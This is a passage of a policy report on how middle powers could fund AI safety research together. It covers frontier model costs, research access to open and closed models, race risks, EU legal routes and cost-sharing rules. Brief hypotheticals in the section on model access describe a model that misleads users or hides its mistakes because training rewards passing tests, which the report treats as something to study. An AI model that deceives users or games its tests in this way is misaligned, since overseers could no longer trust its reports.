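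*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which European specialists wrote independently of governments and companies, draws a different conclusion from the same costs. It focuses on securing guaranteed access to foreign frontier models because a successful European project would be so expensive. Evidence from 2026 suggests that middle powers could pay for a single large training run without much difficulty. Staying at the frontier year after year would require close to Leicht's budget, and no government has offered more than a tiny part of it.

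### Whether safety researchers need a frontier model of their own

The price of the frontier matters less if safety researchers can do their work without owning a frontier model. They have two alternatives. They can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its weights, or they can get permission to use a company's closed model. The two give researchers different powers, and so does training a model themselves:

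| Research task | Open-weight model | Company's closed model | Model the laboratory trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour and safeguards | Yes, but rarely on the most capable models | Yes, including the newest | Yes, on its own models |
| Studying internal computations | Yes | Only if the company gives access to the weights | Yes |
| Finding out how training causes a dangerous tendency | Partly, by training the model further | Only with the company's help | Yes |
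| Checking a company's claims about its closed model | No | Yes | No |

Open-weight models are good enough for much of this work. Ho and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers need a model's weights and design but may not need the latest model. According to the blueprint, open models trail closed ones by three months for some capabilities and by more than six months in general. An open model as capable as today's best closed ones would probably appear before a one-year grant ended.

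Researchers may not be able to count on this in future. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish models that could help someone build a weapon, which would widen the gap. Leicht adds that followers learn from the models they can use and observe, so they will fall further behind if the best ones stay inside American companies and agencies. A laboratory could still use a model it had already downloaded, but researchers would learn less and less from it about the systems that companies were running.

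Developers also seldom publish everything that went into a model. Someone who downloads the weights can see that the model misleads its users and test whether further training stops the behavior, but will find it much harder to learn which stage of the original training caused it.

Ordinary access to a closed model is often enough to test its behaviour. Ho and colleagues say that researchers can develop evaluations and red-team models through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. Deeper access is harder to negotiate because a visitor could copy the model's weights, use its answers to build an imitation or learn how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing research internally before publication.

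Permission can also end suddenly, as the June cut-off showed. Leicht believes that the cut-off's effect on allies was an accident of domestic politics. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected a foreign research team, because ending access was not the company's decision. This risk is the best safety argument for a model that middle powers own themselves.

Studying a European frontier model would help researchers understand advanced AI in general, but it could not show whether the newest Claude or GPT model is safe. Hospitals and banks in member countries use those models, so researchers have to test them directly. Even a successful joint laboratory would need access agreements with American companies unless its members stopped using American AI. It might get better terms, since its members would have something to offer in return.

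Full control of training is most useful for finding causes. Suppose researchers suspect a model learns to hide mistakes because training rewards it for passing tests. They could train 20 versions that differ only in how they are rewarded, and compare them. Researchers cannot run that experiment from the start of training with an open-weight model or an API. But the versions can be small. A laboratory could train 660 models at $10 million each for $6.6 billion, the blueprint's estimate of the cost of a single leading run in 2028.

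Some problems may appear only in the most capable systems, and a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Petropoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI has admitted that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful AI. Someone therefore has to test new methods on full-size models. A fund could pay a company to test them during a planned training run, and might start with a middle-power developer such as Mistral. That would be far cheaper than a separate frontier programme, although the company could refuse or insist on keeping the results secret.

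Leicht argues that a *fast-follower*, a developer that stays some months behind the leaders, is a poor answer to dependence on the United States. If the US government restricts access to the best models, a weaker model would not make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, countries may as well buy access. The same kind of laboratory looks much more attractive for safety research. Researchers could examine the internals of its models, retrain them and publish the findings, and most of their conclusions would not depend on having the strongest model.

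EFAI could fill part of that role if its members wanted it to. A tenth of its reported computing time would be 10 million GPU hours a year, worth $20 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is about three times the computing credits that Amazon promised the whole Alignment Project. University teams outside the seven countries could use this time too, if the founders allowed them to.

### Whether the laboratory would add to a race

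A joint laboratory that did reach the frontier would add a competitor to a field where developers already feel pressure to release models before they fully understand them. American companies might shorten their testing to stay ahead, and China might see the laboratory as a sign that the West was extending its lead. Governments would then have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, partly for the sake of safety, on a project that increased the pressure on all developers to move quickly.

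Supporters reply that the laboratory would not be under commercial pressure. The blueprint says it would have no duty to pursue short-term profit or market share. CFG similarly hopes that the European initiative will escape the pressure to "release or perish" and have time for riskier research. A non-profit with five years of guaranteed money could hold back a model for six months of further tests much more easily than a company that needs to raise new capital.

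But most of the plans reintroduce commercial aims. The CERN for AI would earn money by licensing technology, and the Oxford partnership would give members' firms cheap access to its models. CFG says the European initiative intends to hand successful projects to private investors. Leicht wants coalition governments to steer their companies towards the laboratory's models and eventually sell part of the laboratory on the stock market. The laboratory would be freest from commercial pressure in its early years, when its models were weakest and a hasty release would do the least harm.

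Politicians can also be impatient for results. Leicht expects public support to fade and individual members to look for a way out, and hopes for a frontier model within two years of the launch. A minister defending a share of $125 billion a year will want something to show before the next election. If the laboratory's safety team then asked for a delay, member governments would face much the same pressure to refuse as a company's board.

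Rivalry between states is a separate source of pressure. Belfield compared private, national and American-led allied projects on seven qualities and ranked the allied one first on five, including safety and the likelihood of staying peaceful. These rankings are judgements, based on the reasoning that several governments would have to agree on any dangerous step, which would make a secret programme or a surprise attack difficult. The partnership could also reassure rivals by showing them some of its test results.

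A laboratory owned by middle powers would share some of these advantages but not the biggest one. Belfield's partnership would reduce the number of competitors by absorbing them, and might eventually become the only customer for the best chips. Middle powers cannot make OpenAI or Google join, so their laboratory would leave every existing competitor in place.

Ho and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that a neutral coalition with strong technology of its own could calm a race, though they call the idea speculative. Countries would have less to fear from falling behind if they could rely on the coalition's models, and no single power would control the technology. The suggestion comes from their discussion of a joint body for developing and sharing advanced AI, which they kept separate from the AI Safety Project. The idea fits badly with a blueprint that promises its members stronger armed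 forces, since other countries would have little reason to regard such a coalition as neutral.

The laboratory would also create another set of valuable model weights that spies and criminals could try to steal. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals or a disloyal employee. Companies may have improved their security since then, but a new institution with staff and data centres in several countries would have to build its defences from scratch.

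The race objection grows stronger as the laboratory gets closer to its goal. EFAI, with computing time equal to about 11,400 chips, is unlikely to frighten anyone into releasing a model early, but Leicht's project, with three million chips, might. Governments that mainly want safety research can avoid most of this danger by deliberately keeping their own models behind the frontier, but those that want independence from the United States cannot accept that limit.

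## Legal and budget routes for spending public money across borders

A grant fund would cost far less than a frontier laboratory, but a government still needs legal authority to spend taxpayers' money in another country. Parliaments approve budgets for stated purposes, auditors check where the money went, and many national research agencies may pay only institutions at home. Governments have six main ways to work within these limits, listed here from the smallest commitment to the largest:

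| Route | Who holds the money | Who decides | Real case | Time to first grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national calls with shared review | Each government | A joint panel ranks, each agency approves its own share | Digging into Data Challenge | About 11 months |
| One government's fund | The host government | The host's officials and reviewers | Alignment Project | Under 7 months |
| Association to Horizon Europe | European Commission | The EU sets the topics, independent experts rank proposals | South Korea | Probably over 2 years |
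| EU Joint Undertaking | The undertaking | A board of the Commission and participating countries | EuroHPC | Over 3 years |
| Independent foundation | The foundation | Its own board and experts | CEPI | 32 months |
| Treaty organisation | The organisation | A council of member states | CERN | Nearly 5 years just to exist in law |

The times for the first two cases run from the opening of the call for proposals, so they leave out earlier planning. The times for the other cases run from a public proposal or, for South Korea, from the EU's decision to negotiate.

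### Separate national calls with shared review

In the loosest arrangement, several agencies publish the same call, one panel reviews all proposals, and each agency pays the winners in its own country. American, British and Canadian agencies did this in January 2009 with the Digging into Data Challenge, which funded computer analysis of large collections in the humanities. They announced eight winning teams that December. No agency had to send money abroad, so none needed new legal powers.

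The drawback is that a team with members in Canada and Japan needs both agencies to have money left in the same year. A budget cut in one country can stop a project that the panel ranked first.

The regulation that governs the EU's research programme (EUR-Lex, 2025) lets the European Commission issue a joint call for proposals with a non-EU country, one of that country's agencies, an international organisation or a non-profit. Each side appoints some of the reviewers. The Commission could therefore run an AI safety call with UK AISI or the Canadian charity CIFAR without creating a new organisation. Applicants would still have to meet the EU programme's usual eligibility rules.

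### Paying into one government's fund

A government can also pay into a programme that another government runs, usually under a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not legally binding. The host holds the money and applies its own budget rules. The Alignment Project is the closest example in AI, although Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian teams. UK AISI could move quickly because it already had staff and the power to award grants. British Treasury rules discourage paying recipients before they need the money, which probably explains why the project pays most teams in arrears.

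The partners have little protection if the host changes its plans. A memorandum cannot oblige next year's parliament to vote for more money, and a partner's only real sanction is to stop paying. When UK AISI postponed the second round, Canada and Australia had no vote on the decision.

### Association to Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. *Globalising FP10* (Renda, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes it as the largest public research programme in the world, with a budget of €95 billion. Through *association*, a non-EU country pays into the programme and its researchers may compete for grants on nearly the same terms as researchers in member states.

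The programme has three main parts. Pillar I pays for basic research and researchers' careers, Pillar II for joint projects on shared problems and industrial technology, and Pillar III for turning inventions into businesses. A call on AI safety would fit best in Pillar II, which has €52.4 billion (Asaf, 2026, *Horizon Europe*). Pillar II's section for digital technology, industry and space started with about €13.5 billion. A safety call of €100 million, several times the size of the Alignment Project, would have used less than 1% of that.

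The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, South Korea and Japan have all signed association agreements. The parts open to each are in EU Grants' *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026), which came out 20 days before Japan signed:

| Country | Parts open to its researchers | First budget year | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | All, with temporary access to the EIC Fund, which invests in start-ups, from 2026 | 2024 | December 2023 |
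| Switzerland | All | 2025 | November 2025 |
| Canada | Pillar II | 2024 | July 2024 |
| South Korea | Pillar II | 2025 | July 2025 |
| Japan | Pillar II | 2026 | July 2026 |

Association does not let organisations from these countries apply together without an EU partner. Most projects need at least one organisation in a member state and two more in other member or associated countries. A team from Toronto and Tokyo could apply with a university in Munich, but not alone.

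#### How the EU sets the payments

To set a country's standard payment, the EU divides the country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its own and multiplies the result by the budget of the parts the country has joined. It then adds a fee, normally 4% of the payment.

The Asian and Canadian agreements started far below that level. Under its association agreement with the EU (EUR-Lex, 2025), South Korea pays fixed sums of €6 million for 2025, €7.5 million for 2026 and €9 million for 2027, plus a fee that rises from 2.5% to 4%. South Korea's economy is about a tenth the size of the EU's, so the standard formula would cost it around €700 million a year. Canada's payments rise from €16.1 million in 2024 to €32.1 million in 2027 and total €96.4 million, according to *European Commission releases details of Canada's contribution to EU's framework programme* (Agence Europe, 2024). The Canadian government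 set aside €99.3 million, according to *Canada's Association to Horizon Europe has been Formalized* (Larder, 2024). The difference is about 3%, so it may be the fee.

Britain pays about €2.4 billion a year, according to Agence Europe's *A political agreement has been reached on UK's participation in Horizon Europe*.

#### How the EU corrects them

A country's researchers may win much more or less funding than their government paid, so EU law requires an automatic correction. The British version protects the EU better than it protects Britain. Euronews (2023) reported that Britain's net gain cannot exceed 8% over two consecutive years. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Decision No 1/2023 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2024) makes Britain bear the first 16% of the loss if British researchers win too little.

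Suppose Britain pays €2.4 billion and its researchers win €1.8 billion, leaving a gap of €600 million. The EU corrects only the part of the gap above 16 per cent of the payment, or €384 million, so it takes €216 million off Britain's bill two years later. The real calculation also allows for programme money spent outside competitive grants. The British government expects a correction of this kind to lower its payments in 2026–27, according to Science|Business' *UK expects Horizon Europe contribution clawback*. Any reduction still due after 2027 counts only towards a later EU programme that Britain joins, which gives Britain a financial reason to stay.

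Renda and colleagues describe a general rule for other countries that ignores gaps of up to 8% either way between a country's contribution and what its researchers win. The South Korean agreement has no such margin. Three years after each payment, the two sides settle the whole difference between South Korea's contribution, adjusted in the same way, and what its researchers won. South Korea ends up paying for its own winners plus a fee, as in a virtual pot. Its contribution to a safety call would therefore not help pay for a better team in Germany, except as a temporary loan.

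Finance ministries wanted a limit on the bill, so the agreement lets South Korea ask to suspend its association for the following year if its researchers win more than one and a half times what their government paid. The government would save its main contribution, but South Korean researchers could not compete for that year's money. Japan may ask for the same once its researchers have won more than 80% of its payment, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

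#### Control and exclusion

Associated countries help fund the programme, but EU law bars association agreements from giving them any decision-making power over it. South Korea's representatives may attend committee meetings as observers and speak, but they must leave when members vote. South Korea must also admit EU auditors to the premises of any organisation that receives a grant.

Article 22(5) of the regulation lets the EU keep associated countries out of calls for research related to the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The EU may accept only organisations in member states, or may also admit those in selected partner countries. In exceptional cases it may also exclude organisations based in the EU or an associated country if a non-associated country or its companies control them. Google DeepMind in London has an American owner, so the EU could exclude it even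 from a call open to Britain.

Before admitting South Korean or Japanese organisations to a sensitive call, the Commission may ask their governments whether EU researchers can join equivalent national programmes, and whether the country screens foreign investment and will report planned takeovers of grant winners. It may also ask them to promise not to restrict exports of the results to EU countries during the project and for four years afterwards. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous cyber tool secret might hesitate to agree.

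These limits apply in a limited number of cases, according to the European Commission's *Research Security* page. A call on the reliability of medical chatbots would probably stay open to everyone. Research on AI-enabled hacking or on protecting model weights from theft is much more likely to count as a security matter, and the EU would benefit from British expertise on both subjects.

#### How long association takes

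EU governments authorised talks with South Korea on joining Horizon Europe on 15 May 2023, according to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website. Negotiators finished in March 2024, but South Korea asked for more rounds, and they initialled a revised text that September. South Koreans could apply for grants from January 2025, six months before the official start (Agence Europe, *South Korea is now associated with Horizon Europe programme*, 2025). Carleton University tells its researchers to expect up to eight months between the close of a call and a final grant. The first South Korean grants therefore probably came more than two years after the EU authorised the talks.

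Japan moved faster. Its Horizon Europe talks began in November 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Negotiations on Japan's association with Horizon Europe framework programme set to conclude* (2025), and its researchers could apply for funding about 13 months later.

Political disputes can take much longer to settle. Britain missed the first three years of the programme after Brexit. Switzerland lost full access from 2021 to 2024 because of wider disagreements with the EU, and its government paid for Swiss researchers' share of projects. Renda and colleagues found that even short interruptions did lasting damage to research networks. By contrast, Canadian participation in proposals rose by around 300% after association. Because the agreements already exist, the EU could open a safety research call to all five countries without negotiating a new fund.

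### A Joint Undertaking under Article 187

If the EU and several governments want a separate organisation, Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them create a *Joint Undertaking*, an EU body with its own budget, staff and governing board. After consulting the European Parliament, national governments create it through a Council regulation, which needs a qualified majority rather than unanimity. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/2085* set up nine at once.

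EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers, has its own regulation, which the Council adopted in September 2018. Seven countries had signed a declaration in March 2017 to build such machines together. EuroHPC chose the sites for its first eight supercomputers in June 2019, and the first projects from its own research and training calls began in 2020. The initial budget was roughly €1 billion, about half from the EU and half from the participating countries. The budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion, including contributions from industry.

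The speed is respectable for an organisation that had to buy some of the world's largest computers. A safety fund would have no machines to buy, but it would go through the same legal stages. EU law also requires the Commission to show that no simpler form of partnership would achieve the objectives, and that the work needs long-term, closely integrated cooperation. A programme of grants to universities might fail that test, because an ordinary Horizon Europe call can already pay for them. A programme that combined grants with reserved computing time would have a stronger case.

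In a Joint Undertaking, each participating country pays towards a project according to what its own organisations request, unless they all agree otherwise, so national money is not automatically pooled. Associated countries can take part, and Britain joined the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2024. But Britain has access to only part of EuroHPC's work because it does not belong to Digital Europe, the separate EU programme that pays for much of the equipment. A safety undertaking that drew on several EU programmes could restrict any non-EU member in the same way.

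### The EU budget for 2028 to 2034

Association and Joint Undertakings both depend on the EU's long-term budget, and the current one ends in December 2027. The next is due to be worth nearly €2 trillion over seven years, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). The institutions have put forward different sums for the research programme within it:

| Proposal for the next Horizon Europe | Amount |
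|---|---|
| European Commission | €175 billion |
| Cypriot presidency of the Council, June 2026 | Just under €168 billion |
| European Parliament's research committee, November 2026 | €200 billion |

The Cypriot figure comes from News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026) and the committee's from The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Seven university associations also want at least €200 billion, with the first calls in January 2028, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026). Part of the increase would only offset inflation, since €200 billion spent over those years is worth €177 billion in 2025 prices. Even the lowest proposal is well above the current budget, so a shortage of money would not keep a safety call out of the programme.

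Article 312 of the treaty requires all 27 national governments to approve the EU's long-term budget and the European Parliament to consent to it. A single government can therefore delay research money over an unrelated dispute. Hungary and Poland blocked the current budget for several weeks in late 2020 because they objected to rules tying payments to the rule of law. The regulation for the research programme needs only a qualified majority of governments and the Parliament's agreement, but the programme cannot spend money that the long-term budget does not provide.

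In June 2026 EU leaders were aiming for a draft budget deal in October (Euronews, *EU leaders aim for October draft deal on €2 trillion budget*, 2026). On 25 November members of the Parliament were still warning António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, that they might reject the budget unless it grew (Euronews, *MEPs warn Costa*, 2026). Several governments want to pay less. If the governments miss the deadline, the treaty extends the previous year's spending limits, but the new research programme still needs its own law. Last time that law was late, as Horizon Europe's budget period began on 1 January 2021 and its regulation is dated 28 April.

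Associated countries face further uncertainty because their present terms cover only the programme that ends in 2027. South Korea and Japan have framework agreements that let a joint committee add a new programme, which should shorten the next negotiation. But South Korea's payments are fixed only to 2027, and the GDP formula applies afterwards unless the two sides agree to adjust it.

Renda and colleagues also expect the next programme to be less open to partners. The Commission designed it mainly to make European industry more competitive and linked it closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which could further limit access. Renda and colleagues recommend admitting trusted partners to research on sensitive technologies, including AI, under security rules that are clear in advance. A ministry in London or Tokyo that wants to fund safety research through the EU in 2028 does not yet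 know the programme's budget, how much it would have to contribute, or which calls its researchers could enter.

### An independent foundation

Governments can avoid the EU's budget cycle by paying into a private, non-profit organisation, which holds the money and chooses projects under its own rules. Each government signs a grant agreement and answers to its own auditors.

#### The Human Frontier Science Program

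Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, proposed the Human Frontier Science Program at the G7 summit in Venice in June 1987. The organisation that runs it opened in Strasbourg in 1989 as a non-profit association under local French law and made its first awards in 1990. It pays for basic research in biology by teams whose members work in different countries. Its budget is somewhat over $50 million a year, and a team can receive up to about $500,000 a year for three years.

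Members pay into one budget and scientists from many countries judge the proposals, but a member's researchers are not guaranteed grants equal to its contribution. Japan made this possible by supplying most of the early money. Current members include the European Commission, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. All the natural core members of an AI safety fund have thus accepted a merged budget in another science, though Canada avoided one in the Alignment Project.

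The size and form would suit AI safety research well, but the timetable would be too slow. Applicants wait about a year between a first outline and an award, and a frontier model can be obsolete by then. Basic biology also raised fewer worries about security and commercial advantage when the programme began than AI safety research does now. The United States is a member, so middle powers could copy the design but would need their own organisation.

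#### CEPI

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Companies had neglected these vaccines because few customers would buy them before an outbreak. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, three vaccine specialists proposed a $2 billion fund in July 2015. CEPI became a legal entity in Norway in 2016 and launched at Davos in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. In March 2018, it signed its first funding agreement, worth up to $37.5 million, with the Austrian company Themis.

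CEPI made its first award 32 months after the idea for it was published. Once established, it moved much faster. In January 2020 it announced money for three Covid-19 vaccine projects within two weeks of the publication of the virus's genome. An AI safety foundation would take about as long to create, but it could respond about as quickly in an emergency if governments set it up beforehand.

The founding coalition is also worth copying, because three governments and two foundations were enough to start and others joined later. Private donors already spend far more on AI safety than middle-power governments do, so they could supply much of the first budget while governments obtained approval for their own contributions.

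However, CEPI had a short list of diseases and could measure progress by whether a vaccine passed its trials. Safety researchers have no comparable test of whether alignment has improved, which makes it harder to tell a finance ministry what its money would buy. Norway could also draw on its aid budget because the vaccines would protect people in poor countries. Most research on frontier AI would not qualify as aid, so ministries would have to fund it from science or security budgets, where it would compete with domestic projects.

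### A new treaty organisation

The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953, and CERN came into legal existence on 29 September 1954, once enough of their parliaments had ratified it. The first accelerator started up in 1957. CERN's members now together pay over 1 billion Swiss francs a year. Each has one vote on the council, which needs a two-thirds majority to approve the research programme and its budget.

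In February 1952, before CERN's treaty was ratified, 11 countries signed an interim agreement that created a provisional council, which chose Geneva as the site and started designing the accelerators. Governments that wanted a treaty organisation for AI safety could likewise set up an interim body to give grants before ratification. Without one, an organisation proposed today would not legally exist, or be able to give grants, until late 2031 if it took as long as CERN.

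The delay mattered less in physics because an accelerator stays useful for decades. CERN's first large one, which started in 1959, still supplies particles to newer machines, whereas a new AI cluster loses much of its value within a few years. Physicists also needed a single enormous instrument that no European country could easily afford alone. Most safety researchers can work at their own universities with grants and rented computing, so supporters of a "CERN for AI" can cite this precedent more easily for a joint laboratory than for a fund.

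CERN's convention also rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results public. The same publication rule would suit most alignment research, but it would prevent an AI safety organisation from withholding a method for breaking a model's safeguards. An AI treaty would need an exception, and negotiators would have to agree on who could use it.

The main attraction of a treaty is that it is hard to leave. No member of CERN could give notice of withdrawal during the first seven years. Either side can end Japan's association with Horizon Europe on three months' notice, although projects already under contract would continue. This difference should matter to a young researcher deciding whether to build a career in alignment.

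## How members would divide costs, grants and results

Whatever its legal form, a joint fund needs its members to agree on what each pays, whose researchers receive the money and who may use the findings. These decisions affect one another, since finance ministers will offer less if they expect most of the grants to go abroad and may offer more if they expect exclusive rights to the results.

### What each member pays

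A *contribution key* is the rule that sets each member's share of the budget. The simplest key is equal shares, under which five members of a £100 million fund would each pay £20 million. South Korea would probably refuse this because its economy is much smaller than the EU's. Equal shares work better among members with economies of similar size, or for a small budget that pays only for an office and a few staff.

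CERN's council calculates each member's share of costs from its average net national income over several recent years, and may cap a member's share or reduce it in special circumstances. If the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea used this formula, the EU would pay a little over 60%. Capping the EU's share at 40% would make the fund less dependent on one member, but it would raise the other four members' contributions by about 60%.

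The key also affects voting power. If votes were proportional to contributions and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the EU could pass anything with the support of one other member, and the other four could pass nothing without the EU. If each member had one vote, members that together paid less than 40% of the budget could decide how to spend all of it. Brookings recommends requiring a supermajority for major decisions, so that no single member can dominate or block them, and leaving technical decisions to professionals.

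With *voluntary pledges*, each government pays what it likes. The Alignment Project raised money quickly this way, but its backers made no visible commitment to a second round. The European Space Agency (ESA) combines pledges with an income key. About 20% of its members' money pays for mandatory activities, mainly science, to which each country contributes a fixed percentage of its GDP. The other 80% goes to optional programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation, in which each country chooses how much to invest. An AI safety fund could likewise require contributions to a core budget that guaranteed several years of grants, and offer optional programmes on topics such as AI-enabled hacking.

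### Payment in kind and the trouble at ITER

Members can also make *in-kind contributions* of staff, equipment, data or compute instead of cash. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, relies on them more than any other large scientific project. The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States bear about 9% each. The members provide most of this as finished components, which lets each member spend the money at home and gives its companies experience with fusion technology.

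The members also divided single components among themselves. South Korea and Europe each make some of the nine sectors of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel. When the first sectors arrived, their edges differed too much from the design for the welding machines to join them. Repairs to the sectors and to cracked cooling pipes contributed to a new schedule in 2024, which moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost.

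ITER's central team had limited power to prevent such problems, because national agencies placed the contracts. A design change that helped the whole machine could raise one agency's costs, which gave that agency a reason to resist it. ITER also credits each member with an agreed value for a component, whatever it costs to make, so nobody knows exactly what the reactor has cost.

The results of AI safety research do not have to be physically joined, so a fund for it would avoid the worst of this, but it would still have trouble valuing contributions. Suppose a government offers a million hours on a public supercomputer and claims credit for $2 million. The offer costs the government little if the machine would otherwise have been idle, and it is worth little to researchers who need a different type of chip. To avoid giving too much credit, the fund could accept only what it would have bought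 anyway and credit it at the price it would have paid.

### How geographic return works

*Geographic return* is a rule that a member's researchers or firms receive work in proportion to what the member paid in. ESA measures it with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = member's share of the value of contracts ÷ member's share of contributions

A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 8% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. ESA's ideal is a coefficient of 1 for every member. It weights contracts by their technological interest, presumably so that it cannot compensate a country for missing out on advanced work by giving it routine work of the same price. It also calculates the return for each programme separately, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another.

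A rule adopted in 1997 requires each country's coefficient to reach a set level by the end of a given period, according to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*. ESA sometimes allows only companies from named countries to bid. Companies that want to lead a project therefore choose partners partly by nationality, and ESA audits them to check where they really do the work. ESA's founding convention requires it to use free competitive bidding unless this conflicts with its other aims.

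AI research would be harder to assign to a single country. A professor in Toronto might employ a researcher in London and rent chips from an American company. Crediting the whole grant to Canada would hide that part of the money went to the United States.

### One fund divided in three ways

In a hypothetical example, five members pay a total of £100 million into a fund, roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. Reviewers rank all the proposals together, and the highest-ranked £100 million worth come mostly from the United Kingdom, the EU and Canada.

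| Member | Pays in | Value of its best proposals | Return coefficient in a common pot | Funded in a virtual pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | £62.5m | £30m | 0.48 | £30m |
| Japan | £13.1m | £5m | 0.38 | £5m |
| United Kingdom | £11.9m | £40m | 3.36 | £11.9m |
| Canada | £6.9m | £20m | 2.90 | £6.9m |
| South Korea | £5.6m | £5m | 0.89 | £5m |
| Total | £100m | £100m | 1.00 | £58.8m |

In a *common pot*, the members merge their money and the fund spends all £100 million on the best proposals, whatever their country. But British researchers receive more than three times what their government paid, while EU researchers receive less than half of what the EU contributed. A European finance minister would have to explain why £32.5 million had gone to researchers elsewhere.

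In a virtual pot, where each member pays only for its own successful applicants, British and Canadian money runs out, so £41.2 million of top-ranked proposals go unfunded. The EU, Japan and South Korea together have the same amount left over. They could keep it or spend it on their own lower-ranked proposals. Spending it would bring every return coefficient to 1.

A *mixed pot* puts part of each contribution into a shared reserve. Suppose that each member first uses the rest of its money to fund its own best proposals, and that the reserve then pays for the best ones still unfunded, wherever they are:

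| Share of each contribution that goes into the reserve | Top-ranked proposals funded | EU money spent outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| None (virtual pot) | £58.8m | £0 |
| 20% | £74.5m | £12.5m |
| 50% | £97.2m | £31.3m |
| All (common pot) | £100m | £32.5m |

To give top-ranked proposals an extra pound, some member must spend that pound abroad. A mixed pot cannot remove this conflict, but it lets members decide in advance how much of their money may be spent abroad. In this example, a 20% reserve is a real compromise. A 50% reserve would fund nearly all the best work but would be hardly any easier for the EU to accept than a common pot.

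### What geographic return costs and why ministries want it

Most of the available evidence against geographic return consists of complaints and official judgements. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reports that the rule has often forced ESA's main contractors to choose subcontractors from a particular country, and that people in the industry often blame it for delays. A European Commission report quoted in *ESA is reviewing its geo-return policy* calls the rule "a source of economic inefficiency" that makes Europe's space industry less competitive. Neither source estimates how much money the rule wastes. European companies once held about 40% of the world market for heavy launchers and satellites while working under the rule, so it did not prevent them from competing.

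ESA loosened the rule in response to the criticism. Under a new structure described in Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024), a company that wins a contract may choose how to spend the contract's value, starting with launch contracts. The space industry is cautious about going further. *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the industry's trade association, Eurospace, calls for a balance between simpler procurement and the interests of member states, especially "emerging" ones, whose companies might win little in open competition.

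A finance ministry can easily check whether its country received work worth what it paid, but nobody can measure precisely what Canada gains from a theorem proved in Munich. The British government treats the return of work to Britain as a measure of success, and its *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* credits the UK Space Agency with a "concerted and successful effort" to raise it. Supporters also argue that guaranteed work gives governments a reason to pay. This argument is especially strong at ESA, where about 80% of members' funding is optional.

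Geographic return could therefore produce more research despite funding some weaker proposals, if it brought in enough extra money. In the invented example, strict geographic return spends £58.8 million on top-ranked proposals and £41.2 million on weaker ones. If each pound spent on the weaker ones achieves half as much, the total result equals that of a £79.4 million common pot. Geographic return would then be the better choice if members would contribute over about a fifth less without it.

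The effect of favoring underrepresented countries depends on how much worse the weaker proposals are. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. If many of those were nearly as good as the winners, a modest preference for underrepresented countries would have lowered quality only slightly. But a rule that forced a fund to spend large sums in a country with few alignment researchers would soon require it to fund proposals that weren't good enough for the shortlist. A milder option is to use nationality only to choose between proposals with almost equal scores. The members could also spend part of the budget on training researchers in countries that produce few good proposals, which would give those countries some return on their contributions without lowering the standard for grants.

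### The contest to host Europe's AI gigafactories

Expensive equipment is harder to divide than grants because it has to be housed in a particular place. EU governments are competing to host the AI gigafactories for which EuroHPC opened bidding in July 2026. Brookings describes disputes over where the computing capacity will be located, whose national company will lead, who will pay and which country will get the jobs.

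The rules of the EU's AI gigafactories call resemble a virtual pot, because guidance that EuroHPC JU wrote before the call opened requires each government to pay only for a site on its own territory. If no site there wins, the government owes nothing, though it may still buy computing time elsewhere. Eighteen governments have agreed to buy computing time jointly from the winning sites, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Independent experts evaluate the bids without the governments' involvement. The call also spreads the benefits by requiring seven gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

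Governments must at least match the EU's funding for AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU can contribute at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. In the first phase, the EU offers up to €100 million for each of four smaller projects and up to €200 million for each of three larger ones, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*. Portugal has promised up to €200 million for a joint bid with Spain. Matching shows that a government is serious, but the requirement may also exclude a country with cheap power and plenty of land because its treasury will not pay.

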